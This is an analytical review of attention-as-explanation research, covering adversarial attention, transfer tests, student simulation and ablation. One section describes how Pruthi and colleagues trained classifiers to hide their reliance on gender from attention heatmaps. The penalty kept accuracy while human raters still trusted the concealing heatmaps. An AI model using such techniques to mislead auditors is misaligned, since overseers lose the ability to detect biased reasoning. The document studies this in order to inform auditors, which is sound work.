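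Three features of the set-up make such adversaries easy to find. First, there are many free directions, up to 177 for a review of 179 tokens. Second, the search only has to keep the probability within 0.01 of the original, which is a loose constraint when the prediction is confident. Wiegreffe and Pinter show a review containing "brilliant and moving performances" that the model scores above 0.998. A score of 0.998 corresponds to a weighted sum of about 6.2, but any sum above 4.4 stays within the tolerance. Third, the search runs separately on each text, so the substitute weights for one review need not follow the same rule as those for the next. Jain and Wallace concede that the model's attention layer might score these weights as unlikely.

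The test still has some value. A low maximum, as in model A, is good evidence that the output depends on where the weights fall. A high maximum shows that other hidden states could have supported the same prediction, but not that the model used them.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model that computes its own attention weights with one set of parameters for all texts. For each text, with $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original (base) model, the loss is

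$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term rewards matching the base model's predictions, and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the base model's. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The table compares models trained with $\lambda=0$, which only imitate the predictions, with the adversaries that had the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4.

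| Data set | TVD and JSD, imitation only | TVD and JSD, adversary | F1, base model | F1, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 and 0.098 | 0.015 and 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.008 and 0.056 | 0.017 and 0.481 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.032 and 0.075 | 0.036 and 0.514 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| IMDb | 0.011 and 0.043 | 0.014 and 0.405 | 0.902 | 0.906 |

On IMDb the adversary's predictions differ from the base model's by 0.014 on average, only 0.003 more than with plain imitation, while the JSD rises from 0.043 to 0.405. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose these settings by their results on the test set, so the F1 scores may be slightly too high, but the pattern holds across all four data sets.

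In their experiments, the IMDb adversary trained with a larger $\lambda$ reaches a JSD of 0.691, so its heatmaps have almost nothing in common with the base model's. Its F1 is still 0.888, above the 0.879 obtained with equal weights. On Diabetes, pushing the JSD to its maximum lowers F1 to 0.645, below the 0.706 obtained with equal weights. A model can therefore classify film reviews using almost any set of positions, but it can't do the same for hospital summaries.

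Plotting TVD against JSD for each value of $\lambda$ shows the same pattern. Most of the curves stay low until JSD is high, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. For the diabetic summaries, TVD rises early. Jain and Wallace's text-by-text weights lie well below all the curves, with a larger JSD for less change in output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say these weights considerably exaggerate the effect. That seems fair for the size of the effect, but a consistent model with an average JSD of 0.4 or 0.5 is also a serious adversary. SST is the exception, with erratic results. Its JSD jumps from 0.150 to 0.514 when $\lambda$ moves from 0.00052 to 0.000525, so one shouldn't rely on a single setting.

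When such an adversary exists, people who see only predictions and heatmaps have two conflicting explanations of nearly the same behaviour. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, this would be evidence against attention as an explanation. Without that assumption, each heatmap could be right about its own model. Failure to train an adversary is more reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how hard one tried.

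### Hiding a word that the model uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss rewards any difference in attention. Someone who wanted to conceal a bias would rather keep attention away from a few compromising words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built a penalty for this. If $I$ is the set of words to hide, they add

$$R=-\lambda\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Bigr)$$

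to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is zero when the hidden words have no weight and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

Their main example is a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM with attention was 96.4% accurate, and gendered words received 50.3% of its attention. With the penalty, accuracy was still 96.4%, but gendered words received 0.08% of the attention. A model trained on biographies without gendered words was only 93.3% accurate.

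That three-point gap leaves some doubt about whether the penalised model still used gender, but a second data set leaves much less. The task was to identify a person's gender, and the labels came from the pronouns in the text. The LSTM was 63.3% accurate when the pronouns were removed and 100% accurate when they were kept and the penalty was applied, even though they then received less than a millionth of one percent of the attention.

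Pruthi and colleagues traced how this works by setting the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent layers had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A simpler model that doesn't mix information between tokens fell to about 50%, so it did depend on the tiny weights. Training had made its vectors for the pronouns longer, which compensated for those weights. A token adds its weight times its vector to the average, so a weight of 0.008 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.8.

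They then showed three graduate students heatmaps from the surgeon task, covering 50 biographies for each of three models. For each example, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

| Heatmap from | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust rating |
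|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model with the penalty on gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students distrusted the second set of heatmaps because those heatmaps usually put all the weight on one uninformative token. The third set still highlighted words like "medicine", and the students found it nearly as credible as the original. There were only three students, but they agreed almost perfectly with one another.

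The deception didn't always succeed. When the models had to judge a film-review sentence placed next to an irrelevant one from Wikipedia, forcing attention off the review lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 61.0%. BERT, a much larger pre-trained transformer, stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to keep attention off the review and remain accurate.

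An auditor can therefore treat high attention on gendered words as a useful warning, as in the ordinary model, but can't conclude from low attention that a model doesn't use those words, especially if the people who trained it had a reason to hide that it does.

### Tasks with two texts

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers that read a single text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that in these models the weights merely act as a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, so they don't reflect the model's reasoning. They expect attention to be meaningful when the weights also depend on a second text, such as a question.

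Training with equal attention weights reduced accuracy far more on tasks that pair two texts than on tasks with a single text. On SNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%. On bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions, it fell by 44 to 50 points. Shuffling a trained model's attention weights reduced accuracy on these tasks by a similar amount or more. On single texts, training with equal weights reduced accuracy by about half a point on average.

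But much of this collapse follows from the architecture. In their SNLI model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence affects the result only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence, and 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that the weights carry indispensable information about the second sentence, but not that the most highly weighted words in the first are the reason for the answer.

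Calling attention a gate also doesn't settle whether its weights explain the prediction for a single text. A gate can determine the output by shutting out a word, and setting the weights equal at test time lowered their own IMDb model's score by 6.3 points.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most highly weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb reviews, annotators said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and in 12% after the weights were shuffled, but the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly after shuffling. The heatmaps for single texts were therefore plausible, but the predictions mostly didn't depend on them. For bAbI, by contrast, shuffling reduced the share of correct answers from 98% to 24%.

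Translation is a better test of the claim that attention weights are meaningful when they depend on more than one text, because researchers can compare the weights with known word alignments. On Multi30k, which contains English image captions with German translations, Vashishth and colleagues found that equal weights cut the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 31.3 to 20.9. Pruthi and colleagues trained translation models on the same captions and penalised attention to the English word that corresponds to each German one. This reduced the share of attention on the aligned words from 20.6% to 7.0%, but BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the share to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6, which was still higher than the 18.5 they got with equal weights.

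The result was starker on an artificial task, reversing a sequence of symbols, where exactly one input symbol determines each output symbol. The ordinary model put 94.1% of its attention on that symbol. A penalised model put 0.01% there and was still 99.8% accurate, while a model with equal weights was 88.1% accurate. Some of the penalised models attended one or two positions to the side, and others attended only to the first hidden state. So a model's accuracy can depend on its attention weights even when a heatmap of those weights highlights the wrong token.

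### Transformers and current language models

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so destroying it completely is bound to hurt performance. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT, performance dropped substantially, even on single texts. This shows that the model needs attention, but not that a particular heatmap explains a prediction.

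More telling evidence comes from transformers that solve the same task with different attention. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, with two layers and one head, on a formal language of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. Their attention patterns mostly didn't single out the last unmatched open bracket, even though a model has to identify it to choose correctly. The patterns also varied greatly with the random starting values. Over 40 training runs, the average squared difference between patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

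Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, and the uniform-attention models they trained were over 99% accurate. If the vectors of a matched pair of brackets sum to zero, averaging over the whole string leaves only the contributions of brackets that are still open. Later parts of the network can compute the answer from those, so the attention weights don't have to be concentrated on the relevant bracket.

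This is a toy language, and the patterns come from separately trained models, so each pattern might faithfully explain its own model. The variation also depends on how constrained the rest of the network is. When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer to passing on each bracket's type and depth, the average difference dropped to 0.24. Lopardo and colleagues cite two related results. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer learning topics could reach a nearly optimal loss with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated. Cui and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to a counting task, one in which attention depends on which tokens are present and one in which it largely does not.

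Replacement tests have also changed how people study larger models. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), results like Jain and Wallace's helped move researchers from looking at attention patterns to intervening on the heads that produce them.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya applied the test to four models that generate text: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Because earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help such models retain context, they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head. Adding 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, but measured attention to these tokens rose by only 16% in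 OPT and 24% in the smaller LLaMA.

The extra attention brought no reliable benefit. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer distances, so its net change was about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but that result is based on two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it, and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

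The conclusion fits the older results, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The shift in attention is modest, and Dangal and Shakya verified it only at a distance of 5 tokens. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, and give no separate measure of the output for this experiment. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the null results concern the models' behaviour.

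Their second argument comes from a retrieval task, in which a model has to rank the right made-up name above three others. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, the smaller LLaMA in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Attention had declined by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the model that kept the most attention also retrieved best, although Dangal and Shakya say that the results run against what attention would predict. The comparison doesn't refute a link between attention and retrieval, though three models of different sizes can't establish one either. Stronger evidence for their argument is that OPT and LLaMA both retrieved names better at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts changed as well.

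*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which describes a method that alters attention using a graph of concepts, avoids the first of these problems. It treats a change in attention as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a change in the model's output. It pairs each attention measurement with the same measurement taken with the method switched off, and with a comparison of outputs using the same retrieved documents.

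## Testing whether the weights help a different model

In an LSTM, the hidden state at almost any position can contain information from the whole review, which is why so many different sets of attention weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore tested the weights in a classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights improve that classifier too, they presumably reflect something about the words and not only about the LSTM. This experiment is the basis for the claim of a "meaningful model-agnostic interpretation".

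### The guided MLP

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the LSTM classifier as usual and record its attention weights on every training and test text. These weights, written $g_t$, are the guide.
2. Remove the LSTM and its attention layer. In their place, put a small layer that transforms each token's embedding $x_t$ without any input from its neighbours: $u_t = \tanh(Wx_t + b)$.
3. Average the resulting vectors with the guide's weights and pass the average to the final layer: $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot \sum_t g_t u_t)$.
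4. Train $W$, $b$ and $\theta$ with the guide fixed, then test on new texts, again with the guide's weights imposed.

Moving $\theta$ inside the sum turns the output before $\sigma$ into $\sum_t g_t\, s(w_t)$, where $s(w) = \theta \cdot \tanh(Wx_w + b)$ is a single score for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. The model therefore can't use context by itself. "Brilliant" has the same score in "a brilliant film" as in "far from brilliant", and only the guide can weight it differently. In the slides for their talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter call it a "bag-of-word-vectors" model.

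They compared the LSTM's weights with equal weights, with weights the MLP learns through its own attention layer, and with weights from one of their adversaries, which are LSTMs trained to match the original's predictions using different attention weights. The table's first row, which they did not report, gives the F1 of a classifier that labels every text positive, calculated from the class counts in their test sets.

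| Guide | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every text labelled positive | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four data sets, the MLP scores highest with the LSTM's weights, lower with weights it learns itself, and lowest with equal weights. With the LSTM's weights, it also scores higher than an LSTM restricted to equal weights, although by only 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to suggest that the attention layer matters more for these tasks than the part of the model that processes the words.

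Much of the benefit probably comes from filtering out irrelevant words. The average Diabetes summary has 1,858 tokens, so with equal weights, a decisive word contributes only 1/1,858 of its score. In a 19-token SST sentence, it contributes 1/19. This would explain why replacing equal weights with the LSTM's adds 0.349 on Diabetes but only 0.012 on SST. The MLP's own weights already achieve 0.295 of the 0.349 gain on Diabetes.

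### Small margins and the Anemia exception

The claim that the LSTM's weights contain information the MLP couldn't learn on its own depends on the difference between the third and fourth rows. That difference is 0.054 on Diabetes, 0.011 on Anemia, 0.007 on SST and 0.017 on IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter report one score per cell, without standard errors or repeated runs.

The SST test set has 1,725 sentences in two equal classes, so a margin of 0.007 is about 12 sentences. That margin would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two versions disagreed on no more than about 37 sentences. Such close agreement is unlikely for separately trained classifiers that each get around 300 wrong.

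Their results for the adversaries also give an estimate of the noise in F1. Some of these models have attention very close to the original (a JSD of 0.10 or less), so differences in F1 among them are mostly noise. Their F1 scores span 0.012 on SST, which is larger than the margin in question. The span is 0.010 on Diabetes and 0.001 on Anemia and IMDb, well below the margins there. The estimate is rough because these models are LSTMs, not MLPs, and there are only two to five of them per data set. Still, it seems reasonable to disregard SST and to take the ordering on Diabetes and IMDb seriously.

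Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that if the adversary's weights were a true alternative to the original weights, they should guide the MLP just as well. The adversary's weights guide it poorly on three data sets, and on SST the MLP's F1 is lower than it would be if it labelled every sentence positive.

On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights do as well as the LSTM's (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which most summaries are positive and positive summaries tend to contain a few telltale tokens that an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversary therefore ended up closer to the original attention than on the other data sets, with a JSD of 0.576 against 0.615 or more.

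That can only be part of the reason. A JSD of 0.576 is still large when the maximum is 0.69, and on IMDb an adversary with a JSD only 0.04 higher lowered F1 from 0.905 to 0.700. Most cases are positive, which raises every score in the column, but equal weights get just 0.873, so the adversary's weights did help. Anemia therefore has a true alternative by Wiegreffe and Pinter's own criterion, though they don't draw this conclusion. Two heatmaps with little in common can both pass the transfer test, perhaps because a long summary mentions the condition in several places.

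### From "useful" to "not model-dependent"

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the LSTM's weights must encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent" because they help token-level models that have no access to context, but the results support a narrower claim.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested one kind of donor and one kind of receiver, and the receiver is the donor with its middle removed. The receiver also trains with the guide in place, so it can adapt to any regularity in the weights, even one unrelated to importance. As with the equal-weights test, a good F1 doesn't show that any single heatmap is accurate. In their slides, they recommend guides more modestly, as a way to judge "token-output correlation".

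The receiving MLP also gets context indirectly through the guide weights, so it is misleading to say that it has no access to context. Its own layers have none, but the guide weights come from a bidirectional LSTM that has read the whole text. For example, the MLP must give the word "diabetes" the same score in "type 2 diabetes" and "no history of diabetes". If it learns its own weights, the word's score before the softmax is also the same in both phrases. The LSTM can give the word a high weight in the first phrase and a low weight in the second, which makes the MLP appear to handle negation. One could fairly call this difference importance, since a negated mention is a bad reason to diagnose diabetes, but it comes from the LSTM's processing of the context.

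### Do the weights carry the verdict?

Taken further, this point becomes an objection to the whole experiment. The donor's weights may help because they reveal what the donor predicted. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't raise this possibility. The argument below is based on the design of the test, not on experimental results.

A donor could put 0.9 of its weight on "the" when it predicts that a review is positive and 0.9 on "was" when it predicts that the review is negative. The receiving MLP can then learn a score of +4 for "the", −4 for "was" and 0 for every other word. On any review that contains both words, the weighted sum is at least 3.2 if the donor's prediction is positive and at most −3.2 if it is negative, which $\sigma$ turns into probabilities above 0.96 and below 0.04. The MLP therefore reproduces the donor's prediction on every such review and passes the transfer test, even though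 neither word has anything to do with sentiment.

Training does not push an ordinary LSTM to develop such a code, but a milder version is likely. Many reviews contain both praise and criticism. If the LSTM encodes the whole review as positive and therefore puts more weight on the praise, the MLP receives a selection of words that already favours the LSTM's prediction.

Researchers have described leakage in other explanation methods. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, observe that methods which select a few features for each input tend to encode extra information in the selection. They derive the conditions that rule this out and show that existing methods don't meet them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when a method explains the predicted class, the features it ranks highest can make that class look more probable than the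 complete input does. Attention weights could also leak the prediction, because they come from the same hidden states.

If the attention weights fully revealed the LSTM's predictions, the MLP would score about as well as the LSTM. Its F1 is within 0.022 of the LSTM's on every data set and slightly higher on IMDb. This could be because the weights reveal the predictions, but the same result would be expected if they simply highlighted the right words.

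The adversary's failure is the best evidence against the objection. Its weights also come from an LSTM that has read the entire text and classifies well. The LSTMs used as guides have an F1 of 0.815 on SST and 0.905 on IMDb. If weights computed with full context automatically revealed the LSTM's prediction, the MLP would have done well with these too, but it scored only 0.592 on SST and 0.700 on IMDb.

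However, this doesn't rule out that the ordinary weights leak the LSTM's prediction. The adversary's weights can fall on words unrelated to its prediction, such as the single uninformative token that usually took all the weight in the surgeon heatmaps. If that token is the same kind of word for both classes, the weights don't leak the prediction. Nothing in an ordinary LSTM's training steers its weights away from words that match its prediction. On Diabetes, the adversary is also a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 of 0.690, which may partly explain why its weights fail as a guide.

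### Teaching a student to imitate the model

One remedy is to give the second model the explanations during training but not during testing. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to graduate admissions. An applicant who studies past decisions may learn to predict new ones, and should learn faster if the committee has explained its reasons. An explanation that only encodes the decision doesn't help, because the applicant has already seen the decision.

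In one version of this test, a teacher model labels texts, an attribution method marks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and a student model learns to give the same labels as the teacher. The test measures simulation accuracy, the share of unseen texts on which the student and teacher agree. The student learns from the marked tokens in one of two ways. Attention regularisation penalises the student when its attention differs from a uniform distribution over the marked tokens. Multitask learning trains the student to predict both the label and which tokens are marked, and works even for students without attention.

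The teacher was a BERT model with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb. As controls, Pruthi and colleagues trained students without explanations, with random tokens as explanations, and with explanations that deliberately encode the label by marking the first 10% of tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for four of their settings. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual text, and layer conductance follows the same idea through one chosen layer.

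| Tokens marked by | BERT, regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 8,000 | LSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 | LSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random choice | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Label code | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
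| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention ranked first among seven attribution methods for BERT students of two sizes, under both ways of learning. It still ranked first when Pruthi and colleagues marked 5%, 20% or 40% of the tokens instead of 10%. These results are better evidence for transfer than those from the guided MLP, because the student has only the text at test time.

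Attention's lead is less clear with LSTM students, which matter most for a claim about transfer between architectures because they differ most from the teacher. Its average rank was 2.0 for the LSTM without attention, and 2.5 and 1.0 for an LSTM with attention under the two ways of learning. The LSTM without attention also gained from marks that explain nothing. With 4,000 reviews, random tokens raised its accuracy by 4.7 points and the label code by 6.3, compared with 7.0 for attention. Most of the gain from attention therefore seems to come from having a second task to learn. With 8,000 reviews, attention beat random tokens by 1.9 points.

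High simulation accuracy could also mean that the student has become good at sentiment analysis. The teacher is right about 93.5% of the time, so a student that labeled every review correctly would agree with it on about 93.5% of them. The BERT students that learned from attention agree on 95.2% and 96.6%, so they must share some of the teacher's mistakes. But with 8,000 reviews, the student without explanations also exceeds 93.5%. It would help to know how often each student agrees with the teacher on the reviews the teacher gets wrong.

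In a small study, attention explanations didn't clearly help people predict the teacher's output. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations of the teacher's predictions, then asked them to guess its predictions on 20 more without explanations. They chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. The workers guessed 69% correctly after attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random explanations, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

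Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, use the same measure but also train the explanation to score better on it. The teacher stays fixed, but each of its attention heads receives a trainable coefficient, and the explanation is a softmax over the weighted sum of the heads' scores. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions and explanations, and training then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the student's error on further texts without explanations. For IMDb, the teacher was a small transformer with 48 heads. They trained five students for each setting and reported the median simulation accuracy.

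| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Gradient norm | 81.66 | 82.98 | 84.78 |
| Gradient times input | 84.83 | 81.15 | 83.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 |
| Attention, mean of all layers | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.91 | 83.15 | 91.47 |
| Attention, learned coefficients | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

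The learned combination performs far better than the rest, as expected, because it was optimised for the measure used to score it. The two rows above it are more relevant to someone who already has a heatmap. With 2,000 reviews, ordinary attention helps a great deal, and the last layer is the better source. With 500 or 1,000 reviews, the last layer is worse than no explanation.

The ranking of ordinary attention also varies on other tasks. Fernandes and colleagues trained students to imitate a model that rates translations, then measured the correlation between student and teacher scores. With 4,200 examples, the correlation was 0.772 both without explanations and with last-layer attention, 0.819 with attention averaged over all layers, and 0.854 with the gradient norm. On a set of small photographs, attention from all layers added about one percentage point.

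The design also favours attention somewhat, because every student learns from explanations by adjusting its own attention. The results depend on how the students do this. In the translation task, they combined their attention heads with a function that sets many of them to zero. When Fernandes and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, the score for attention from all layers fell from 0.819 to 0.735, below the score without explanations. They advise caution about judging explanations by this measure alone.

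### Passing token scores between language models

Since 2025, engineers have transferred attention-based token scores between language models on a much larger scale, though their aim is speed. Large models take a long time to process long prompts, so *Speculative Prefill* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) has a small model process the prompt first and pass on only the parts that seem important.

The small model reads the whole prompt and generates a few tokens of an answer. For each prompt token, Liu and colleagues take the highest attention weight it receives in any layer or head and average this over the generated tokens. They use several generated tokens because attention weights tend to be higher at the beginning of a prompt and close to the output, regardless of content. They then smooth the scores, divide the prompt into chunks and keep those with the highest averages. When they used a Llama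 model with 8 billion parameters to select text for one with 405 billion, keeping only 10% of the tokens preserved most of the quality on question answering but made summaries worse.

Both models in that experiment come from the same family. In *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill*, Upasani, Raju and colleagues (2026) repeated it across families with different architectures and tokenizers. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about very long documents, DeepSeek-R1 answered 58.3% correctly with the full prompt. With about 6% of the prompt, it answered 54.1% correctly when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model selected the text and 47.9% when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. Upasani and colleagues conclude that the attention scores used to select the text depend mainly on the task and the structure of the text, not on the particular model.

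Not all their results support this equally. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the receiver, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 29.6% with a Qwen reader and to 29.4% with a Llama reader. But the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and there was little accuracy to lose. In one retrieval test, shortening the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 80% to as much as 93%. Upasani and colleagues explain that the comparison with the full prompt required a memory-saving technique that can discard information. The drop was larger when the task was to find errors in large code bases, where DeepSeek-R1 went from 74.4% to 62.4% with 15% of the prompt.

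They compare the selected chunks with the full prompt, but not with an equal number of random chunks. Without that baseline, which corresponds to the equal weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, one can't tell how much of the retained accuracy is due to attention. The DeepSeek-R1 result is the most persuasive. The two readers differ by 6 points at the same prompt length, so the choice of chunks clearly matters.

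Galim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs*, compared the scores directly. They found a strong correlation between the token scores of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one when they replaced the smaller model with a larger one. They also prove that, for a single attention layer with identical inputs, two models with close outputs must have close attention weights. This is compatible with the adversaries because the theorem has demanding conditions. The outputs that must be close are whole vectors at each position, not one probability, and the token vectors must be distinct enough that no small group of them can substitute for another. Model B's tokens each contribute only one score, and the scores are nearly equal, so very different weights can produce nearly the same output.

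The selected tokens can also convey the small model's answer to the other model, because the small model has started to answer before the scores are computed. This helps when the goal is to save time. *CLAA* (2026) even ranks prompt tokens by the attention they receive from the finished answer, and treats this ranking as an upper bound for practical methods. Using the selection as an explanation calls for caution, because the retained text may be whatever supports the answer the small model was about to give. Upasani and colleagues also average the scores over chunks of 32 tokens or more, so a successful transfer doesn't justify a claim about any single word.

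### A protocol for a transfer test

Anyone who can read a classifier's attention weights and train small models can use the following procedure. It extends Wiegreffe and Pinter's test by checking whether the weights leak the classifier's prediction. The checks in steps 3 to 5 are proposals that none of these studies has tried in this form.

1. Record the donor's weights on the training, validation and test texts. Choose at least two receivers with different architectures, one of which processes tokens without context.
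2. Train each receiver with equal weights, with weights it learns itself and with the donor's weights. Use five or more random seeds, choose settings on the validation set, and compare the versions on the same test texts with a paired test. If the donor's weights don't beat both alternatives by more than the variation between seeds, there is no evidence of transfer.
3. Replace each donor weight with that word's average weight in the training texts, rescale the weights in each text to sum to 1, and train the receivers again. This removes context from the guide. If the gain survives, the weights reflect the importance of words in general. If it disappears, the gain depended on context, and possibly on the verdict.
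4. Keep only the donor's weights on function words such as "the" and "was", rescale them, and train a receiver to predict the donor's label from those words alone. Do the same with equal weights on the same words. A clear advantage for the donor's weights means that they encode its verdict.
5. Train a student to imitate the donor, with the weights available in training but not in testing. Include random tokens and a label code as controls, and report agreement separately for the texts that the donor misclassifies.
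6. If the receiver is a language model that reads a shortened prompt, compare the selected chunks with random chunks and with the chunks that share the most words with the question, at the same total length.

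## Testing whether removing the most attended tokens changes the prediction

A transfer test shows whether the highlighted tokens are useful for the task. To test whether a particular model depended on them, researchers remove them and check whether its prediction changes. They do this either at the attention layer or in the input text, and the two methods can give different results.

Ablation at the attention layer keeps the hidden states of the full text, sets one attention weight to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1 and recomputes the output. This tests whether the weights identify the hidden states that the output depends on. Ablation of the input removes the word itself and reruns the whole model, so every hidden state that contained information from the word changes too. This second test is closer to what people usually want to know, since they read heatmaps as being about words.

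In model B, removing the hidden state at "brilliant" barely changes the output, because the other positions all have token scores of about 1.8. But an LSTM could give "the" and "was" such high scores only by copying the sentiment of "brilliant" into their hidden states. If B does this, deleting "brilliant" from the text would change all four states, and the prediction could change sharply.

### Removing one item at the attention layer

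Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights in the attention layer to test attention against the lowest standard it might be expected to meet. By this standard, the weights should correctly rank that layer's own inputs by importance, whatever the earlier layers do to the words. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training.

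Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words in each sentence and a final one over the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the final layer, so in the hierarchical models they removed whole sentences.

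In one test, researchers removed the item with the highest attention weight from each text and, separately, a random item, then measured how much each removal changed the output. Removing the most attended item nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost the same.

They also recorded decision flips, which are changes in the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of test texts for hierarchical models with recurrent encoders. An encoder is the part of the model that mixes information between positions before the attention layer.

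| Data set | Only the most attended sentence flips the decision | Both sentences do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

In 1% to 3% of texts, removing a random sentence flips the decision but removing the most attended one does not. So if only one of the two sentences matters, it is usually the one with the higher weight. But removing the most attended sentence leaves the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, although the texts average only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

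### Removing items until the decision flips

Because single removals do so little, Serrano and Smith kept removing items, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. The ideal comparison is with the smallest set that flips the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset, so they used three other rankings instead: a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the weighted-sum form of the output, the gradient for a positive prediction is proportional to the token score $s_t$, so the product ranks tokens by $\alpha_t s_t$, their contribution to the sum.

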